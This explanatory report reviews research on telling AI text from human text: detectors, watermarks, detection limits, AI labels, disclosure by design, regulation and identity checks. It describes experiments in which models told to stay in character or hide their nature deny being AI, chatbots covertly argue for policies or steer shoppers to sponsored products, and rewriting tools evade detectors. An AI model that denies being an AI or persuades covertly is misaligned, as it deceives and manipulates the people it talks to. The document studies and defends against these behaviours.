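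On average, the judges gave AI participants an 88% chance of being human, compared with 78% for real people. Although three in 98 is so low that the judges might have been too trusting, making them more suspicious would probably have led them to accuse more humans than machines. They judged mostly by whether a participant's personality and emotions seemed authentic, and a language model can easily imitate both.

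The news report is recent, but its judges included older models, ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from early 2025. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, newer models picked the human more often, with GPT-3.5 right in 40% of pairs, GPT-4 in 48%, GPT-5.1 in 68% and GPT-5.5 in 76%. Earlier work fits this pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than guessing in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), and language models were significantly worse than people at judging the transcripts collected by Rathi, Bergen and Jones.

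An AI judge's size seems to matter as well as its age. The AI judges in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* were small models that anyone can download. They were 47% accurate, compared with 72% for the people in the same group chats, and labelled too many participants human. When judging speech in *Human or Machine?*, nine general-purpose AI models averaged 45% accuracy, while people averaged 73%.

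The best language models of 2026 are therefore better judges than most people, at least of text by older models. They were released after those models, so they may have seen similar text in training. It is still unknown whether they could recognise a well-disguised model of their own generation.

Software trained for a particular task has a better record. *Human or Machine?* presents a judge that rates a conversation on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and emotional expression, and combines the ratings in a simple formula. The judge did well where the general-purpose models had failed. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the study of six imitation tasks, simple classifiers recognised 91% of the machines' word associations while people recognised 47%, according to D3, a research institute at Harvard.

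Unlike a detector's score, a chatbot's verdict can also come with an explanation if the user asks for one, but the explanation may be wrong. In *Beyond pass or fail*, GPT-5's explanations listed greater detail and readability as signs of AI, but its choices showed that it treated them as signs of a human. A teacher who quotes such an explanation to a student could be citing a reason that played no part in the verdict, or one that counted towards the opposite verdict.

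### Commercial detectors on finished texts

The most favourable evidence for detectors comes from longer texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human passages. These included news articles, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, all from before 2020. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching set of similar length. The error rates varied with the type of text and the model that wrote it:

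| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

The commercial detectors' error rates were generally highest on short reviews. RoBERTa was trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so its failure may show how poorly a classifier performs on text from newer models if nobody retrains it.

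These figures are somewhat optimistic. Jabarian and Imas used the threshold that worked best on these same passages, and chose a separate one for each type of text. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and someone with a different kind of text would not know which to use. However, Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages stayed close to zero with other thresholds. It was also the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing many more AI texts.

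The human passages all came from public collections, so the companies could have trained their detectors on some of them. Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 human novel excerpts, but its actual false alarm rate for such texts could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even at that low rate, a university that checks 100,000 essays a year might wrongly flag 300.

Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that a tool had rewritten to seem human. Pangram mostly handled both. GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unsuitable for very short passages, and they missed more AI text after it was rewritten. Rewriting is a general weakness of detectors because it changes the patterns they rely on, and a detector that handles current rewriting tools may fail on newer ones. Jabarian and Imas therefore recommend regular public audits, similar to regulators' stress tests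 of banks.

Detection accuracy also depends on the kind of text. GPTZero made few mistakes on novels, résumés and news articles, but in the newer *Inverse Turing Bench* it was right only 77% of the time on single conversations.

Russell and colleagues found that the majority vote of five experienced readers beat most of the detectors in the study. But five people cannot read every review on a shopping site, and Jabarian and Imas think the main advantage of software is the amount of text it can check.

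### How a watermark works

A detector looks for differences that a model leaves by accident. With a watermark, the company that runs the model adds a difference on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

1. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list.
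2. It makes every green token slightly more probable, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. Anyone with the key can later rebuild the lists for a text and count its green tokens.
4. If the count is much higher than chance would produce, the text almost certainly came from the watermarked model.

If half of the vocabulary is green each time, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use about 50% green tokens. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the test statistic is

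*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4).

Suppose 70% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. With 200 tokens, *G* is 140 and *z* is about 5.7, a score that fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach by chance. With 20 tokens, *G* is 14 and *z* is 1.8, and about 6% of human messages of that length would have at least as many green tokens. A watermark can therefore identify a page of watermarked text with near certainty, but not a short chat reply.

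The watermark also needs some freedom in the choice of words. If a question has only one sensible answer, such as the name of a capital city, the model will give it whether the token is green or red.

For longer texts, a watermark has two advantages over a detector. Whoever checks for it can calculate the false alarm rate in advance, without collecting examples of human writing. A persona prompt also doesn't remove it, because the software favours green tokens whatever character the model is playing. Thorough rewriting does weaken it, because the new words are chosen without favouring green tokens.

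The greater problem is that a watermark only works if somebody adds it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google uses a related method called SynthID for text from its Gemini models. But a person who runs a downloaded model such as LLaMa-3.1 controls the software that chooses the words and can leave the watermark out. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote a text, even though finding Google's watermark is strong evidence that Gemini produced it.

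### Is there a limit to detection?

As models get better at imitating people, even the best possible detector might stop working. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, and proved that every detector obeys the limit

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing. For any set of possible texts, the model and a person each have some probability of writing a text in that set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do and 1 if the two never write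 the same text.

In the proof, the texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so the detector's hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. AUROC is also the area under the curve of hit rate plotted against false alarm rate. The highest curve this limit allows starts at TV, rises by the same amount as the false alarm rate until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The area under it is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

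If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI texts is 0.2, for example, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. No detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could then catch more than 21% of the AI ones.

The theorem doesn't give the size of TV for real models, but it can be used in reverse to work out how different two kinds of text must be for a detector to do as well as it does. If we treat GPTZero's 89.4% on pairs as a rough estimate of its AUROC, TV for the Turing test conversations must be at least 0.54. The human judges' 54.6% would have required a TV of only about 0.05. So the machines' writing in those games differed from people's much more than the judges' results alone would suggest.

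*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies to this argument. It accepts the limit on AUROC but points out that the total variation distance (TV) between human and model writing depends on how much text the detector has. Unless a model writes exactly as people do, TV approaches 1 as the detector gets more of the model's texts, and the limit on AUROC rises towards 1 too. The amount of text needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single text, so if a new model halves that value, a detector needs about four times as much text.

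A detector that flags 60% of AI messages and 40% of human ones is right about a single message 60% of the time. If it checks 25 messages from the same account and goes by the majority, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 messages about 98%.

This calculation assumes that each message is independent evidence, which is too optimistic. Someone who naturally writes like a language model will do so in all 101 messages, so checking more of them could turn one mistaken flag into a confident false accusation. *Inverse Turing Bench* also found no simple relation between conversation length and judges' accuracy, though it had few long conversations.

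The two arguments are compatible, and which matters more depends on who is checking. A person checking one short message from a stranger has so little text that the limit may leave them close to guessing. A dating site or survey company can examine everything an account has written, so it has a much better chance of detecting AI even if each message looks human.

### What the software can decide alone

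Some decisions need little more than a good detector. A shopping site could use one to choose which reviews to hold back for a closer look, because a mistake only delays an honest review. A researcher estimating what share of a website's articles are AI-written can accept some errors in both directions and correct for them if the error rates are known. In a long text, a watermark alone can also show whether a particular company's model wrote it.

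An accusation of cheating needs more evidence than a detector's score, particularly where AI use is rare, because false alarms can then make up a large share of all flags. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide what share of honest writers it is willing to flag, then set the detector's threshold to match. This makes the risk explicit, but the institution still needs another way to check each case, such as reading earlier drafts or talking with the writer about the text.

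Mixed authorship is harder to judge, because "human or AI" may have no correct answer. A job applicant might write a letter and have a model correct the grammar, have a model rewrite a rough draft in better English, or use a one-sentence prompt to get the whole letter. Jabarian and Imas think detectors may eventually tell at which stage of writing somebody used a model. For now, they suggest a strict limit on false alarms in education, so that a detector is unlikely to flag light editing, although it will then miss more texts written entirely by a model.

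Even a correct verdict on whether a model wrote a message can fail to show whether the message is fraudulent. A bank customer who ran a suspicious payment request through a perfect detector would learn whether a model wrote it, but not whether the account number belongs to the supplier.

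## Whether disclosure and identity checks protect people better than spotting AI

The last premise of the argument from the Turing test to misuse is that noticing the AI would prevent the harm. The bank customer with a perfect detector is a counterexample, but the premise could still hold for many other messages. Researchers can test it by truthfully labeling AI material, which gives people the same information as a perfect detector, and measuring whether the material then influences them less.

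### Labels and persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

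The AI label made almost no difference. Support rose 0.1 points more with the label than without one (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the persuasive effect. About 95% of readers who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it. But the word "expert" may have reassured some people, and older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

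Some earlier work suggests that labels do make a difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes two experiments. In one, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and in the other, people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. Both experiments measured opinions of the messages. Gallegos and colleagues measured whether readers changed their minds about the policy, and they point out that the two don't always go together. A reader can think less of a message because an AI wrote it and still agree with it.

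The result was similar in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 instructed to argue for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. But almost everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without the label, so the label gave them no new information. An earlier experiment cited in the paper is more relevant to the premise. In that experiment, conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

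A third group saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much, so the card protected people much better than telling them the chatbot was an AI. Participants also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The card revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Participants had to exchange at least two messages, whereas in real life some would have left as soon as they read the card.

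Some warnings about a chatbot's behaviour work less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this can harm relationships. Both warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but users remained about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends.

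The title of that paper draws a stronger contrast than its results support. The strongest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and users' belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. The warnings had at most a small effect on the chatbot's influence, but these two changes are too similar in size to show that the warnings affected perceptions much more. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. People can accept a card exposing someone else's campaign without admitting a weakness of their own, which may be why it worked better.

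Shoppers' reactions also suggest that a short label conveys little. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments with 2,012 participants in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored products. When the researchers explained the manipulation afterwards, sales fell by five percentage points among people who had seen a label during the chat, and by almost the same amount among people who hadn't. Most of the explanation therefore seems to have been new even to those who had seen the label.

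### Recognising AI and believing false health claims

A reader might still be more careful after spotting the AI without help. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) looked for such a link in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, a study of 99 students at a Polish university. Each student read one of three versions of a dialogue about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was accurate, one made unsupported claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one described invented electromagnetic fields that come from muscles and realign nerves. Students rated the dialogue's credibility from 1 to 7 and then said whether they thought it was between two humans or involved an AI.

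About 62% of the students recognised that an AI was involved. They gave the dialogues an average credibility of 4.11, compared with 4.18 from students who thought both speakers were human. The content made a much bigger difference. The accurate version averaged 5.3, while the other two averaged 3.7 and 3.4.

The students also completed a questionnaire on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Humbler students found both pseudoscientific versions less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but rated the accurate version about the same as others did. They were no better at recognising AI, so skill at detection doesn't explain why they were less likely to believe the false claims.

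This is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because the researchers measured what students believed about the source and did not assign it. Students who recognise AI may differ from the rest in other ways. Only 28 students thought both speakers were human, so the study could have missed a real difference in credibility of about 0.7 points in either direction. The researchers call the result about humility suggestive, since each version had only 33 readers. But the finding on AI recognition agrees with Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, which randomly assigned who saw the AI label.

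### Which harms depend on a human sender

These experiments mostly used factual arguments and advice, which can persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more human and personal. This is plausible because some messages work only if people think a human sent them.

Fake public support is the clearest case. A thousand letters to a legislator are evidence of public opinion only if roughly a thousand people chose to send them. If one campaigner's software produced them all, they show only what one person thinks, however good their arguments are. The invented survivors and counsellors on r/ChangeMyView are another example.

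Romance fraud also depends on the victim believing that a person returns their affection, at least when the fraudster proposes a shared future. Many of these frauds would presumably end if the victim learned that the partner was a program. Some might continue, because companion apps have hundreds of millions of users who have chosen to talk to an AI, and someone attached to an openly artificial companion could still follow its advice to buy a worthless investment.

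Other harms don't depend on people mistaking an AI for a human. A false claim about a medicine is just as dangerous with an AI label, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with making a weapon already knows it is an AI. Invoice fraud can also work without this mistake, because firms send automated invoices every day. A fraudster could truthfully label a message as coming from an AI accounts assistant and still give the wrong bank details.

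### A model that admits to being an AI when asked

Reliable disclosure would help against harms that depend on the recipient believing the sender is human. An on-screen label is unreliable because whoever builds the website or telephone service can leave it out. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose building disclosure into the model's own behaviour instead. Under their proposal, the model may play any role, but it must clearly say it is an AI if a user directly asks whether it is an AI or a human.

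The proposal distinguishes what a system is from the role it plays. A companion chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that question is about its role, but it must disclose that it is an AI when asked "Are you a human?" Users who enjoy the fiction can therefore keep it, and those who become uncertain can check. Gausen and colleagues considered a standard safe word that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it because many people wouldn't know the word and an attacker would know exactly which behaviour to train away.

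They tested six existing text models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, with 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of operator instructions. Each combination was repeated ten times, giving 7,000 answers per model. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200. Evasive answers counted as failures to disclose, so a failure was not necessarily a lie.

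When instructed to be helpful assistants, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, although one from the company Hume did so much less often. Giving the models a name, age and sex brought the rate below 50% for most of them. The rate fell further when they were instructed never to break character. When they were instructed never to admit to being an AI, every text model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of its answers.

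Longer character descriptions also tended to reduce disclosure, even when they didn't mention AI. A company that gives its customer service bot a friendly personality could therefore unintentionally make it deny being a bot. Gausen and colleagues added an instruction to always disclose when asked, which helped in some conditions. But the disclosure rate stayed below 25%, and was often zero, for models that were also told to hide the truth. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, so a test in one doesn't predict disclosure in the other.

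All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and each test was a single question in English. Newer models may do better. The high rates under plain instructions show that models can learn to disclose that they are AI. Gausen and colleagues suggest training them to treat disclosure as a rule that operators cannot override, as developers already try to do for other safety rules.

Even perfect training would protect only people who ask, and those who suspect nothing won't. Jones and Bergen's judges asked outright in only 19% of their five-minute games, although their whole task was to find the machine. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing kidnapping scams with cloned voices, in which a frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether they are talking to an AI.

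The other gap is that disclosure depends on who controls the model. Gausen and colleagues argue that companies which build on a model cannot remove disclosure if it is built into the model's behaviour. That could be true when the developer runs the model on its own servers. But someone who has downloaded the model can retrain it until the behaviour disappears, or type the reply themselves when asked whether they are an AI. An admission is therefore strong evidence of an AI, but a denial does little to show that the speaker is human. If people came to expect honest answers from every AI, a fraudster's denial would become more convincing.

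### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure in many situations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* distinguish between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. They must also put machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, in generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, or when a text on a matter of public interest was written by AI and not reviewed by a human.

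A provider doesn't have to tell people they are talking to a chatbot if the context makes it obvious, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. The guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they become applicable only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duties in Article 50 don't depend on that adoption.

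The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output from systems that were on the market before August. That period has just ended, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines for noncompliance can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out by August how it would mark text from its Claude models.

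In the United States, several states have passed narrower rules:

| State law | In effect from | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, BOT Act | July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to sell something or influence a vote | No misleading people about the bot being artificial |
| Utah, AI Policy Act | May 2024 | Businesses under the state's consumer protection laws | Disclosure when a customer asks |
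| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | A notice at the start and at least every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | A notice if a reasonable person could be misled, and regular reminders for known minors |

Utah's rule resembles disclosure by design, except that it puts the duty on the business and not on the model's developer.

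These laws work best against companies that have customers, assets and a public name. A romance fraudster already risks prison for the fraud, so a further penalty for failing to disclose adds little deterrence. Authorities also have to find the fraudster, often in another country. The marking duty may still help catch careless criminals who use a large company's service, but those who run a downloaded model can leave out the marks.

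Widespread labelling could even make unlabelled messages more convincing. Suppose that half of 1,000 messages come from AI and that 80% of those carry a label. Of the 600 unlabelled messages, 100 come from AI, so a reader who knows these figures would lower the probability that an unlabelled message is from AI from 50% to 17%. But people with something to hide are the most likely to leave off the label, so those 100 messages would include most of the dangerous ones.

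### Checks that do not depend on the conversation

A company about to pay an invoice can find out whether its supplier sent the bank details without judging the message at all. Several checks work this way, and they establish different things:

| Check | What it shows if it succeeds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The person or firm at that number confirms the request | Whether they are honest, and whether somebody has taken over the number |
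| Signed provenance record | Which device or program produced a file, and which edits it recorded | Whether the scene was staged, and where files without a record came from |
| Personhood credential | A human obtained it and has only one from that issuer | Who the human is, whether they are honest, and whether an AI writes for them |

Calling back is the simplest identity check. The customer ignores any number in the message and rings one from an earlier contract or the back of a bank card. This works against a human impostor, a model or a cloned voice. Hong Kong police described a case in February 2024 in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup doubted an email asking for secret payments, but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. He paid out about HK$200 million and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. Calling head office before paying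 would probably have prevented it.

The check needs an existing relationship, so it can't help someone who knows their correspondent only through a dating site. It raises few privacy concerns because nobody has to hand over new information. People who cannot use a telephone can use any separate channel they already trust, such as a banking app or a visit to a branch.

Provenance records apply a similar idea to photographs, recordings and videos. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or editing program attaches a description of how it made or changed the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, which becomes invalid if the file is later changed. A newspaper could use the record to show that a photograph came from a particular camera and that an editor only cropped it. But the camera would also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a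 deepfake on a screen.

A person can also remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot. Gausen and colleagues add that users may have to know that such tools exist and how to read the results, and that the tools are of little use during a live conversation.

Provenance records could reveal where and when a photographer in danger took a picture. Supporters reply that the standard doesn't require a name and lets publishers remove sensitive details. Viewers may also distrust genuine pictures from people whose older phones don't create records. They can avoid this mistake by treating a missing record as no evidence either way, but that is hard to do consistently if most genuine news pictures have records.

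*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for strangers online to prove that they are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one to keep on their phone. When the holder joins a website, the phone proves that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives only a pseudonym that is different on every site, so neither the issuer nor the websites can link a person's accounts, even if they share their records. The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography, as was the case in 2024.

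The credential limits how many accounts one person can open, but its holder can still let a model write everything, or lend or sell the credential to somebody else. It is therefore much better suited to stopping fake crowds than to stopping a single determined fraudster. Faking a million supporters would require a million people's credentials, which are far harder to get than a million accounts. But changing who leads a close poll would take only the 10 to 52 fake responses that Westwood calculated, and a fraudster might be able to rent that many credentials.

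World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt at something similar. It scans people's irises to make sure that nobody registers twice. In 2025, Tinder's owner, Match Group, announced a trial of World's identity check in Japan. Such a check could show that a human is behind a dating profile, but the workers in romance fraud compounds are human, so they could pass it and then hand the conversation to a model.

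Critics object that a system for proving personhood could be used for surveillance. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting face and iris images there, finding the collection unnecessary and excessive. Adler and colleagues reply that the cryptography can keep the issuer from learning which sites a person uses, and that an issuer doesn't have to use biometrics. This answers the worry about tracking, but the issuer still has to collect some information when people first apply so that it can recognise anyone who applies twice.

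The risk of excluding people is harder to address. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and a government could refuse credentials to its opponents. Adler and colleagues want several independent issuers that accept different kinds of proof, so that no single issuer can exclude someone. But more issuers also let one person collect more credentials, which weakens the limit on fake accounts. Websites could instead admit people without credentials but restrict how much they can post, which would affect honest users as well as bots.
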